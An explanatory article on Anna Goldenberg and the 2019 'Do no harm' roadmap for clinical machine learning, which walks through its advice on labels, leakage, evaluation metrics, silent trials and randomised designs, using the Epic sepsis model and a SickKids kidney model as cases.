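# Anna Goldenberg and "Do no harm: a roadmap for responsible machine learning for health care"

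## How the paper came to be written, 2018 to 2019

"Do no harm: a roadmap for responsible machine learning for health care" is a four-page article on how to bring machine learning, software that learns patterns from past data, safely into patient care. Wiens, Saria and Goldenberg wrote it with ten colleagues. *Nature Medicine* published it on 19 August 2019 as a perspective, a format for argument and advice rather than new experimental results. The roadmap has seven steps, from choosing a problem to regulation and the market.

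Anna Goldenberg is listed last of the thirteen authors, a position customarily given to the senior author in biomedical journals. According to a footnote, she, Jenna Wiens of the University of Michigan and Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins University contributed equally. Goldenberg and Wiens were the corresponding authors. The paper has no further breakdown of the work, so outsiders cannot tell which passages are Goldenberg's.

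Goldenberg is a computer scientist at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto. She studied engineering mathematics and computer science at the University of Louisville and took a doctorate in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, according to her profile at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that supports her work. Her University of Toronto profile also lists postdoctoral training in bioinformatics at the University of Pennsylvania and then at the Donnelly Centre in Toronto. By 2019 she was a senior scientist at SickKids and held its first chair in biomedical informatics and artificial intelligence. She was also an associate professor of computer science at the University of Toronto and associate research director for health at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto.

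Much of Goldenberg's research combines several kinds of data to find out why patients with the same disease differ from one another. Vector Institute's *Anna Goldenberg* gives two examples: predicting which patients need a thyroid biopsy, and predicting the age at which children with a high inherited risk of cancer will develop it. When the roadmap came out, she was also trying to predict cardiac arrest five minutes ahead from signals such as heart rate. "I'm a computer scientist, not a physician," she told Shea in *How SickKids’ new AI expert is revolutionizing medicine*, a magazine interview from the same year. She is now a full professor, and Goldenberg Lab's *What We Do* lists early-warning systems for hospitals among her group's main interests.

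### What a clinical prediction model does

Sepsis, a complication of infection in which organs begin to fail, is a common target for such systems because early treatment saves lives. In the roadmap, a model is a learned mapping from an input to an output. Here the input is data from the patient's electronic hospital record (age, pulse, blood counts and so on), and the output is an estimate of the risk of sepsis. Developers train the model on the records of past patients, using each patient's recorded outcome as the label.

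The labels used to test a medical model can depend partly on what doctors did. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a model from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, on adults at four US health systems. They counted a patient as septic if a standard score of organ failure had risen by two points or more around the time of a suspected infection. They inferred that doctors suspected an infection when the doctors had ordered both a body fluid culture and antibiotics.

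Epic's model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every fifteen minutes, and the hospital chooses the threshold above which a score triggers an alert. Sensitivity is the share of septic patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis it doesn't flag. A lower threshold catches more cases but also flags more patients without sepsis. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises this trade-off across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen septic patient scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without sepsis, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

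A nurse who answers an alert wants to know something else, namely how likely the alert is to be right. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on how common the condition is. If *p* is the share of patients who develop sepsis, then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

At the University of Michigan, the model's AUC was 0.82, and about 4.1% of the hospital visits analyzed involved sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, specificity was 83%. Out of 1,000 visits, the model would therefore flag about 25 of the 41 with sepsis and about 163 of the 959 without it. The PPV is 25 out of 188, or 13%, so roughly seven in eight alerts are false.

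A higher AUC does not guarantee a better PPV either. The model ranked patients better at MetroHealth in Cleveland (AUC 0.92) than at Oregon Health & Science University (0.85), but its flags were right less often in Cleveland (20% of the time) than in Oregon (26%). Sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon visits.

### Many models, few in use

In *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025) screened a random sample of 10,660 articles and estimated that about 148,000 papers developing clinical prediction models were published between 1995 and 2020. Extrapolating to 2024, they estimated a total of nearly 250,000.

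Reports of models in use are scarce by comparison. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, searched for articles from 2010 to the start of 2024 that described a model in use in a clinic and found 37, covering 56 models. The ratio of the two numbers would be misleading, because Saelmans and colleagues left out diagnostic models and some other types, and a hospital can run a model for years without anybody writing an article about it. But correcting for these omissions is unlikely to close such a wide gap.

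Wiens and colleagues took the limited adoption as a sign that current strategies were "far from optimal", and attributed this to people developing models "in silos". Machine learning researchers tended to work on whatever questions came with labelled data, without asking whether a clinician needed the answer. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author at the University of Toronto, told Giroday (2019), in *Framework Stresses Responsible Machine Learning*, the university's news item on the paper, that "most problems in human health are not really solvable by a model." The explanation is plausible, but Wiens and colleagues base it on their experience and give no figures for how many projects failed for this reason rather than, for example, lack of money or a poor model.

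### From a workshop to *Nature Medicine*

The paper grew out of a workshop held just before the August 2018 meeting of Machine Learning for Healthcare, a yearly academic conference. In a press release from the hospital SickKids, *Global, collaborative effort leads to development of a world-first roadmap*, Wiens recalled that an interdisciplinary group met there to discuss "pitfalls, challenges, and roadblocks" to using machine learning in health care. The conference agenda from Machine Learning for Healthcare (2018) does not list the workshop, and the paper includes thanks to the participants but does not name them.

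According to the conference agenda, clinicians could attend a tutorial on machine learning at Stanford University on 16 August while machine learning researchers attended one on health care, including a session on what data a hospital produces "and where, when and why". Two days of talks followed. Joyce Lee of the University of Michigan spoke on what happens "when perfect algorithms meet imperfect healthcare systems", and Mohammed Saeed, later one of the paper's thirteen authors, spoke on unlocking health data for research. "Do no harm" thanks the conference for feedback on its first ideas in a panel discussion, presumably the 75-minute panel on the last afternoon.

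PMLR's *Machine Learning for Healthcare Conference* (2018) lists seven editors of the proceedings. Four of them (Wiens, Finale Doshi-Velez, Ken Jung and David Kale) later co-wrote the roadmap, whose advice to leave the silo matched the purpose of the meeting they were already running.

*Nature Medicine* received the manuscript on 10 July 2019, accepted it only a week later, on 17 July, and published it online on 19 August, a year and a day after the conference closed. The paper credits an editor with managing its peer review, but it is not clear from the dates whether the journal had seen earlier drafts.

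Wiens, Saria and colleagues (2019) corrected the paper within weeks, in an *Author Correction* published online on 19 September and in the October issue. The notice's entry in MEDLINE, the index of medical literature, does not describe the change.

### Who has to take part

The roadmap recommends teams as the remedy for silos and sorts their possible members into three groups in a table. Knowledge experts include clinical experts, machine learning researchers, specialists in health information technology and people who know how to introduce new practices. Decision-makers include hospital administrators, institutional leaders, regulatory agencies, and state and federal government. Users are nurses, physicians, laboratory technicians, patients, and patients' friends and family, whom the paper calls "framily". Elsewhere, the paper adds insurers "when relevant" and calls for ethicists, social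 scientists and regulatory scholars, none of whom appear in the table.

Wiens and colleagues want these stakeholders involved before anyone builds a solution, because the most serious mistakes come at the start. A researcher who does not know how a ward works may choose a question whose answer is useless there. They give the example of a model that predicts death accurately by recognising end-of-life care, so its predictions add nothing to what the care team already knows. One conversation with a nurse on the ward might have prevented this problem, which more computing power will not fix.

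"Do no harm" adds that the problems with the most impact have "champions" at every stage of development and deployment, but it does not define the role. The stages suggest that champions matter because someone has to grant access to the data, someone has to make room for the tool in the working day, and someone has to keep checking it after the researchers have moved on. These are rarely the same person, and a project can fail whenever one hands over to the next.

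Saelmans and colleagues recorded multidisciplinary development for 24 (43%) of the 56 models in use that they studied. They had no comparison group of models that failed, so they could not tell whether multidisciplinary teams improve a model's odds of getting into use. They also judged the risk of bias to be high in 86% of the publications, so getting into use is a poor proxy for being safe or useful, which is the roadmap's goal.

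The table does not specify who leads the team, who can stop a project, or who decides when the groups disagree. Disagreement is easy to foresee. Given the Michigan figures, an administrator who answers for deaths from sepsis may want a lower threshold to catch more than 60% of cases, while the nurses, for whom seven alerts in eight are already false, may want a higher one. The roadmap's recommendation to judge a model at "reasonable operating points" is sound, but someone still has to decide which points qualify.

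The table counts patients as users, although with a hospital alert system the staff use the model and the patients are affected by it. The roadmap does not specify how many patients should join a team, when, or with how much power. The group that wrote it had members from computer science, medicine, health policy and law, but none of them listed a patients' organisation or a school of nursing as an affiliation.

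### Goldenberg's statements and the claim to be first

Goldenberg said in the SickKids press release that most machine learning solutions "are currently being developed in silos", away from the clinical problems and settings that they would affect. "Do no harm" describes the problem in almost the same words.

Her remark on sepsis goes a little further than the paper. Wiens and colleagues warn that a sepsis model developed on adults will probably not suit children, in whom the condition looks different. Goldenberg said that a model meant to predict sepsis in children "would likely have been developed using adult data". She gave no source for this claim about what developers do, but it fits with her working at SickKids, since a children's hospital looking for a model meets this problem before any other. For example, all 227,091 hospital visits in the study by Wong and colleagues were by people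 aged 18 or over, so SickKids could learn very little from even a good result.

She also hoped that the framework would help make clinical decisions "both data-driven and human-driven". She did not explain how to divide a decision between data and people. She most likely meant that a clinician would decide using information from a model, and that people outside the research group would already have had a say in the model's purpose.

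Some of her co-authors stood to gain from wider use of clinical models, and declared their interests. Saria had founded Bayesian Health and held equity in it, and according to the declaration, the paper could affect the company's value. Saeed was a founder, shareholder and chief medical officer of HEALTH at SCALE Technologies. Mark Sendak was a named inventor of Sepsis Watch, a model that Duke University had licensed to Cohere Med, but he held no equity in that company. Doshi-Velez consulted for DaVita, a health care company, and Pilar Ossorio for the drug maker Roche-Genentech. Goldenberg, Ghassemi, Katherine Heller and Vincent Liu declared no conflicts. The paper's stated aim is "accelerating" the move of models into care, and it gives little space to when a hospital should do without one. The declared interests are a reason to notice this emphasis, but they do not make the advice wrong,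 and much of it would slow a company down.

SickKids publicized the paper as a "world-first" roadmap by experts "from across the globe", though every affiliation on it is in the United States or Canada. Giroday called it "the first published guidelines for responsible machine learning in healthcare". Wiens and colleagues did not claim to be first, and wrote that earlier work had tackled particular aspects and that they were offering a comprehensive overview.

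A similar overview had appeared eight months earlier, in December 2018, when Vollmer, Mateen and colleagues (2018) posted the preprint *Machine learning and AI research for Patient Benefit*, with twenty questions for anyone planning or judging a health AI project. The group included staff of the UK's medicines regulator and of NICE, which issues guidance to the health service in England. Their questions run from inception to implementation and cover many of the same topics, including what decision the model will inform, when to involve patients, whether the performance measures suit the clinic, whether the model worsens inequities, and who re-checks it after deployment. They too observed that clinicians never use the vast majority of published models, and they blamed the lack of a specific decision for the model to improve.

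The claim to be the world's first guidance was not limited to journal articles, so Vollmer and colleagues' *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* (2020) counts from its public preprint. The claim holds only among journal articles, since the *BMJ* did not publish the paper until 20 March 2020. The older list also includes a question missing from the roadmap, even though the roadmap's authors declared interests: if somebody commercialises the model, how will the financial benefits be distributed?

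## The 2019 advice on choosing, building, evaluating and reporting a model

The roadmap's first step is to choose a problem whose answer would change what somebody does. Wiens and colleagues take their main example from a popular public benchmark, in which a model uses data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. By 2019 the AUC on this task was approaching 0.9, but some of that performance may come from recognising end-of-life care, which the staff already know about.

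Where a hospital charts that a patient is near the end of life, developers can address the problem by using that entry explicitly, for instance to check how well the model performs on all other patients. Wiens and colleagues don't report how much of the 0.9 would remain after such a check, so their example describes a plausible error rather than a measured one.

Wiens and her co-author Mark Sendak later extended the argument with a different group in *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025). They argue that developers should start from the patient outcome they want to improve and work backwards to the model, because a prediction helps a patient only if it changes a decision and the new decision is better for the patient.

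### Data and labels

Once a team has its question and permission to use the data, Wiens and colleagues want it to ask how, when and why the hospital recorded each item before training a model. They warn about diagnosis codes in particular. Hospitals enter these codes after a visit, mainly for billing, and they may match the patient's actual illness poorly, so developers should not rely on them as ground truth for the labels. The codes can still be useful as inputs if they exist at the moment of prediction, which is true of a code from last year's visit but usually not of one from the current visit.

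Hospitals also record the same thing in different ways, and the roadmap recommends harmonising the data, preferably through top-down policies rather than each researcher's own fixes. Oh, Makar and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *A Generalizable, Data-Driven Approach to Predict Daily Risk of Clostridium difficile Infection*. The University of Michigan's hospitals stored a drug order under an identifier, a main ingredient and a drug class, while Massachusetts General Hospital stored only the identifier and had no electronic record of vital signs. They applied the same method to each hospital's data separately, producing two models, instead of converting the data to one format. This avoids much tedious mapping, but each hospital needs enough cases of its own to train a model.

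Training data must also represent the patients on whom staff will use the model. Joshi and colleagues give a case where this is hard. Some models can detect structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram, a cheap and common test, but the training label comes from an echocardiogram, which costs about twenty times as much. Only patients who had both tests can therefore supply training data. If a hospital then runs the model on everyone who has an electrocardiogram, the prevalence of the disease will differ, and the positive predictive value from the study will no longer apply.

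The last danger in this step is that a model learns a department's habits instead of a disease's biology. Suppose one ward orders a certain blood test for everybody and another orders it only for patients who worry the doctors. An order then indicates that the doctors are worried, but only on the second ward and only until that ward changes its routine. Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, cite a study of laboratory tests in which features of the care process predicted three-year survival better than the patients' physiology did.

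### Ethical questions before any modelling

Health records contain the most information about the people who get the most care. Wiens and colleagues mention algorithms that predict whether a person should have an operation. If the training data record who had the operation, they partly reflect who could reach a surgeon and pay. Developers can correct some of this bias during training, but only if they know to look for it.

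Chen and colleagues, who include the roadmap's co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi, describe a model of acute kidney injury that was trained on 703,782 adults and did worse on women, who made up only 6.38% of the training data. They also point out that Canada, Goldenberg's country, does not record race or ethnicity in its national health databases. Teams that depend on those databases cannot check for racial disparities, even if they are aware of the problem.

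Wiens and colleagues also ask whether inferring missing data can violate a patient's privacy. Smoking status helps to predict lung cancer and much else, and data mining can often fill it in when it is missing. They leave open whether it is ethical to do this for a patient who declined to answer, and whether it is ethical to infer HIV status. Better accuracy does not settle the matter, because a correct guess about HIV exposes what the patient withheld. But a risk estimate that ignores smoking may serve the patient badly. The roadmap advises consulting ethicists before making the guess part of the model.

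Chen and colleagues would start looking for bias even earlier, in how research is funded. Sickle cell disease and cystic fibrosis are genetic disorders of similar severity, but the US National Institutes of Health spends 3.4 times as much per affected person on cystic fibrosis, which is more common in white patients. A team can follow all of the roadmap's advice on bias and still be working on a problem that funders chose unfairly.

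### Label leakage and the *C. difficile* model

Label leakage occurs when information about the outcome gets into a model's inputs or its test data, making the model look better than it is. The roadmap gives two examples. In a well-known chest X-ray dataset, many patients had several images. If a developer splits the images at random, the same person can appear in both the training and the test set, and the model may do well by recognising the person. Splitting by patient prevents this. The other example is a test that diagnoses a disease from speech. If most of the ill people made their recordings at one clinic, the model may learn that clinic's background noise.

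Neither fault can be detected from the AUC, and either can only raise it. Wiens and colleagues therefore also want clinicians to look at what drives the predictions. Their example comes from work by Oh and colleagues, including Wiens.

*Clostridium difficile* is a bacterium that causes a gut infection, often in people already in hospital. Oh and colleagues wanted a daily risk estimate for each adult inpatient, early enough for staff to isolate the patient or take other precautions. They had data on 191,014 admissions from Michigan, with 2,141 infections, and 65,718 from Massachusetts General, with 552. They used logistic regression, which gives each input a weight and adds up the weighted inputs, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The Michigan model had 4,836 inputs.

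When clinicians reviewed the medications that the model associated with high risk, they found oral vancomycin, a treatment for *C. difficile* infection. Doctors who strongly suspect the infection sometimes prescribe it before the laboratory confirms the diagnosis, so the model had learned that patients being treated for the infection tended to have it. This association was useless as a warning because those patients' doctors already suspected the infection. Oh and colleagues therefore trained the model only on data up to two days before the diagnosis, removing the day on which staff took the sample and the day before it for infected patients.

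After the fix, they tested each model on the most recent year of data from its hospital. The AUC was 0.82 at Michigan and 0.75 at Massachusetts General. Half of the correctly flagged patients crossed the threshold at least five days before staff took the sample, which suggests that the models were detecting more than the doctors' suspicions.

It helped that a clinician can read the weights of a logistic regression. Wiens and colleagues don't require this of every model, and write that a model nobody can explain may still be useful. But if there is an explanation and it is clearly flawed, they say the developers should retrain the model before anyone uses it.

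### Why the AUC is not enough

At the threshold that Oh and colleagues chose, the Michigan model caught 28% of infections, and 5.6% of the patients it flagged had the infection. That was nearly six times better than flagging patients at random, since only 1% of all patients had it. Staff would still have to act on about 18 flagged patients to reach one real case. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the action, since extra cleaning is cheap and harmless but a strong antibiotic isn't.

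One cannot answer such questions with the AUC because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no hospital would use. Suppose, for example, that 100 of 10,000 patients will get an infection, and that a hospital can run the same model at either of two thresholds.

| Invented example | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
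| True alarms | 80 | 50 |
| False alarms | 990 | 198 |
| Positive predictive value | 7.5% | 20% |
| Missed cases | 20 | 50 |

Both columns describe the same model, so they share one AUC, which would be about 0.87 if straight lines joined these points on the curve. But a nurse's working day would be very different under the two columns.

To bring in the value of the treatment, Wiens and colleagues suggest the number needed to benefit (NNB), the number of patients a model must flag for one patient to be better off:

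$$\text{NNB} = \frac{\text{patients flagged}}{\text{true cases flagged}} \times \frac{\text{true cases treated}}{\text{patients helped}}$$

If one in five treated cases benefits, the NNB is five times the number of patients flagged per case found. At the lower threshold, the hospital flags 1,070 patients to find 80 cases, or 13.4 per case, so the NNB is about 67. At the higher threshold, it flags 248 patients to find 50 cases, or just under 5 per case, so the NNB is about 25.

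The higher threshold looks much better, but it misses 30 more infections. With one in five benefiting, the hospital would help 10 patients instead of 16. The lower threshold therefore helps six more patients but raises 822 more flags, or 137 for each additional patient helped. That is well worth it if a flag takes a minute of a nurse's time, but probably not if it leads to a week of isolation. The NNB expresses the trade-off in units that a hospital can debate, but the hospital still has to choose, and calculating the NNB requires knowing how well the treatment works. Wiens and colleagues list "how much accuracy is sufficient for deployment?" among the field's unanswered questions.

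### Reporting

When researchers report a model, they need to tell readers where it applies. Some guidelines ask them to publish the whole model, with every weight, but Wiens and colleagues see a risk that another hospital may simply copy it. They note that in the *C. difficile* work, some factors that raised the risk at one hospital were protective at the other. Oh and colleagues found that the two hospitals shared a few factors, such as an infection in the past year (higher risk) and younger age (lower risk), but the rest of the ten strongest factors in each direction differed. A paper should therefore state the setting in which the model was validated, the conditions that must hold, and when not to use it.

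Wiens and colleagues also recommend sharing code and the inputs behind the results, partly because a deep neural network can give vastly different results when only the random seed (the arbitrary number that starts its training) changes. Oh and colleagues had published their code, which lets another hospital train its own model instead of using the original. Wiens and colleagues want researchers who compare models to look beyond accuracy, because a simple, fast model that staff can understand may be preferable to a slightly more accurate one that is slow and opaque.

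### A later test of the advice: sepsis prediction

Epic Systems released its first sepsis model in 2018, the year before the roadmap, so the company cannot have ignored the advice. The model is still a fair test of whether the advice covers the faults that matter, because hundreds of US hospitals adopted it and outsiders then examined it.

The labels for Epic's sepsis model had both of the weaknesses described above. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted cases billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan tested the model on close to 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They used a definition of sepsis closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had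 acted. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model flagged nearly one patient in five, and 12% of those patients had or developed sepsis. It caught 33% of sepsis cases, a figure repeated in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. Among the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

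Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports Epic's reply that the Michigan threshold was low, which produces more false alarms, and that a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina had linked the system to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. Epic is right about the threshold, but that doesn't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Later studies elsewhere mostly support the lower AUC. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 patients or stays and got an AUC of 0.65, though results varied enormously between sites.

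The Michigan study's results are also easy to quote without their conditions. Staff who responded only to a patient's first alert would have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis. Staff who responded to every high score, looking for sepsis within the next four hours, would have to evaluate 109. Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming sepsis management*, list "~109 alerts per true case" in a table without mentioning the four-hour window.

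In a second Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined how much of the model's accuracy came from the doctors. They used 77,582 hospital stays between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They scored each stay by its highest risk estimate up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier.

| Estimates counted | AUC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
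|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before any order suggesting that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, the alerts were correct about as often as a random choice of patients would have been. The orders were for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, and in 85% of the septic stays at least one of them came before the patient met the formal criteria. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage and cite the roadmap for it. It is the same problem as in the vancomycin example, but in a product that was already in use on wards. Wiens, who led the study, said in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the team suspects some of the health data encodes clinicians'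 suspicion that a patient has sepsis.

Leakage explains only part of the drop, because an earlier cut-off also leaves less data, with a median of 22 clinical orders instead of 79. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model without doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. The difference between these two falls is better evidence of leakage than the drop from 0.87, and it is much smaller.

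Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it at four sites and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. When they repeated the harder test, counting only estimates made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. The median correct warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. This is an improvement, as one would expect if the earlier criticisms were right. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

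Some of the roadmap's other warnings still apply. Michigan had to set the threshold at a score of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37, so the same score means different things at different hospitals. The new version is also unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count, so Wong and colleagues had to leave out 30% of Michigan's septic patients. The label is also still a problem. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met the standard definition, which Wong and colleagues used. People answering a survey about sepsis are probably quicker to suspect it than people on a busy ward, but a model can still be late even if it flags a patient several hours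 before they meet the definition.

Researchers also disagree about whether to judge the model once per stay or at each prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. When they judged it once per stay, its AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. This method used a septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset but everyone else's highest score from the whole stay, which they argue overstates the model's performance. When they instead checked each hourly estimate against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop with a similar method, to between 0.75 and 0.85 over twelve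 hours, perhaps because their sites had tuned the model. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts muted later correct ones.

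## Deploying and maintaining models, from the 2019 advice to hospital practice in 2026

Hundreds of hospitals had started using Epic's sepsis model before outsiders tested it. In the roadmap's sixth step, Wiens and colleagues recommend that a hospital first run a new model in "silent" mode, where it makes predictions on live patients and clinical experts review them, but nobody acts on them. If the model performs well, the hospital should then run a clinical study to find out whether using it helps patients. It also has to decide who receives the output and in what form, because even the best model may have no effect if it doesn't fit the way a care team works. After launch, the hospital should keep checking for errors as patients and treatment protocols change.

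A silent run can reveal faults that a test on old records can't, because live data may arrive late, with gaps, or in a form the developers never saw.

### The kidney model at SickKids

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, including Goldenberg, (2022) describe a case of this kind at SickKids. The model was for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney when urine doesn't drain properly. Some cases resolve without treatment, while others need surgery. To tell them apart, doctors repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some children also have a scan that involves a radioactive tracer, a needle and a catheter. The model takes two ultrasound views of a kidney and estimates the probability of an obstruction. Its label was whether the child eventually had surgery.

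The team trained the model on 1,643 kidneys from 294 patients, counting a kidney again each time it was scanned. On a random fifth of this data, the model had an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%.

From August to December 2020, researchers ran the model on new patients while the clinical team treated them as usual, without seeing the predictions. The data covered 523 kidneys, 136 of them obstructed. The AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. Because the model flagged every kidney, its sensitivity was 100%, and checking only for missed cases would not have revealed the problem.

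The team first suspected a change in the patients. The new children averaged 35 weeks old instead of 61, and 42% of the obstructed kidneys were right kidneys, up from 36%. So the team gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney as extra inputs, but the AUC only rose to 0.51. They then set the age to zero for every child, which gave 0.57, and did the same with the side, which gave 0.54. Most of the problem therefore had another cause.

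The team then found that the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Cropping and normalising the new images in the same way had not removed the difference. When the team also saved the processed images as JPEGs and reloaded them, the AUC rose to 0.85 with age and side as inputs and 0.84 without them, which recovered most of the loss. Kwong and colleagues don't test why this worked, but JPEG compression discards fine detail and leaves faint traces, so the model had probably come to depend on features of the compression that a doctor would never notice.

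The threshold was still badly placed, with a specificity of 32% at best. The team retrained the model on the old and new data together and tested it on 711 more kidneys, 75 of them obstructed. With age and side, the model had an AUC of 0.91 and a specificity of 54%. Without them, the AUC was 0.92 and the specificity 52%. The version with age and side would correctly flag about 73 obstructed kidneys and miss two. It would also clear about 343 unobstructed kidneys and wrongly flag about 293, giving a positive predictive value of 20%. Using the model could spare many infants an invasive test, but a silent trial can't show that it does, because nobody acts on the predictions.

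Some of these numbers may be too high. Kwong and colleagues don't say whether their first random split kept all of a child's scans on the same side, as the roadmap recommends for chest X-rays. If it didn't, the original 0.90 was inflated, although the good results on later patients suggest that this was not the main problem. They also don't say whether any child was in both silent datasets. Children had scans every few months, so some overlap is possible, and it would inflate the final result.

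The team's check for bias is weaker than it appears. Sensitivity was at least 95% in every subgroup that included obstructed kidneys, but the 100% for girls is based on six obstructed kidneys, and the 100% for children with both kidneys swollen on one. Kwong and colleagues write that specificity was above 50% in all groups, but their table lists 48% for swelling on the left.

They also surveyed families. Of the 44 who answered, 34 most wanted to know whether their child would need surgery, which is what the model predicts, and 68% supported the use of AI in their care. Some of the others feared that it would replace contact with the doctor. The questionnaire was not validated, but the answers gave the team a concern to address before a clinical trial.

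Wiens and colleagues want clinical experts to see the predictions during a silent trial so that they can spot errors in real time. In the SickKids trial, the treating clinicians didn't see them. That was safer for this model, whose label is surgery, because a surgeon swayed by a high score could make the prediction come true. A hospital could catch errors and avoid this risk by showing the predictions to experts who aren't treating those patients.

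Kwong and colleagues cite the roadmap as one of two published pathways for bringing AI into use, and again when discussing the move from silent trial to clinical evaluation. But the three stages they followed (development, silent trial, clinical evaluation) come from earlier SickKids papers, one of which Goldenberg also co-wrote. Their trial is consistent with the 2019 advice, which they knew, but this doesn't establish that the roadmap caused it.

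### Is it feasible to randomise patients?

A silent trial can only show whether the predictions are accurate. Finding out whether they help requires comparing patients treated with and without the model. Wiens and colleagues accept that randomised trials are often the cleanest way to do this, but they write that randomising individual patients "is not feasible" if a model requires a change in workflow. Their example is a sepsis warning with a new screen that explains each alert. Clinicians would have to work differently from one patient to the next, which could confuse them and might look dangerous to administrators.

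These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't make a trial impossible. With a simple alert, a control patient looks to the nurse like any patient the model hasn't flagged, and nurses deal with such patients all day. However, nurses who learn from the alerts may start to treat control patients differently too, which would hide some of the benefit. The objection is much stronger when the new tool replaces an existing score, because staff on the same ward would then have to use two scoring systems at once.

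Researchers have since tested some clinical AI in randomised trials. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, cite a systematic review that found few randomised trials of machine learning tools, many of them at substantial risk of bias. They also describe two trials of systems that warn of deterioration. In CoMET, a passive display showed staff each patient's risk, but outcomes did not improve. In CONCERN, which uses what nurses enter in the record, mortality fell significantly, but the researchers tested the system largely where they had developed it. These results fit the roadmap's point about presentation, although the two systems differed in much more than their displays. Neither result settles the 2019 claim, which is only about randomising individual patients.

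Kim and colleagues' own trial, VITAL-MD, avoids the problem by randomising hospitals. It tests DeepCARS, a commercial product from the Korean company VUNO that estimates the risk of cardiac arrest in the next 24 hours from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature. Four Korean teaching hospitals started with their usual warning scores and switched to DeepCARS one after another, in random order. This is a stepped-wedge trial, one of the two alternatives that "Do no harm" suggests. Each phase lasted 2.4 months.

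| Hospital | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to switch | Usual care | DeepCARS | DeepCARS | DeepCARS | DeepCARS |
| Second | Usual care | Usual care | DeepCARS | DeepCARS | DeepCARS |
| Third | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | DeepCARS | DeepCARS |
| Fourth | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | DeepCARS |

The roadmap's other alternative is to compare one hospital before and after the switch, with a correction for the season. If a staff shortage began in the same month the hospital started using the model, researchers could not separate their effects. In a stepped-wedge trial, the hospitals that haven't switched yet go through the same shortage and serve as a comparison. A third option, which the roadmap doesn't mention, is to give the model to a random half of the wards or hospitals and withhold it from the other half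 throughout the trial.

DeepCARS also ran during the usual-care phases, but only a research coordinator could see its scores. The control period was therefore also a silent trial, which let the researchers identify the patients the model would have flagged. The main comparison is between flagged patients in the two conditions. Kim and colleagues planned for about 7,000 flagged patients, roughly 3,500 in each condition, and assumed that 6.7% would have a cardiac arrest under usual care and 4.0% with DeepCARS, or about 235 arrests against 140. If the true benefit is smaller than this 40% reduction, the trial could easily miss it.

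The trial also randomises only four hospitals, so an unrelated change at one of them could distort the result. It does not require staff to respond to alerts, so a negative result might mean that the model is poor or that staff ignored it. The researchers are recording responses to help separate these explanations. They set each hospital's threshold to produce about as many alerts as before, and muted repeat alerts on the same day. Similar muting hurt accuracy when Tuttle and colleagues simulated it for sepsis.

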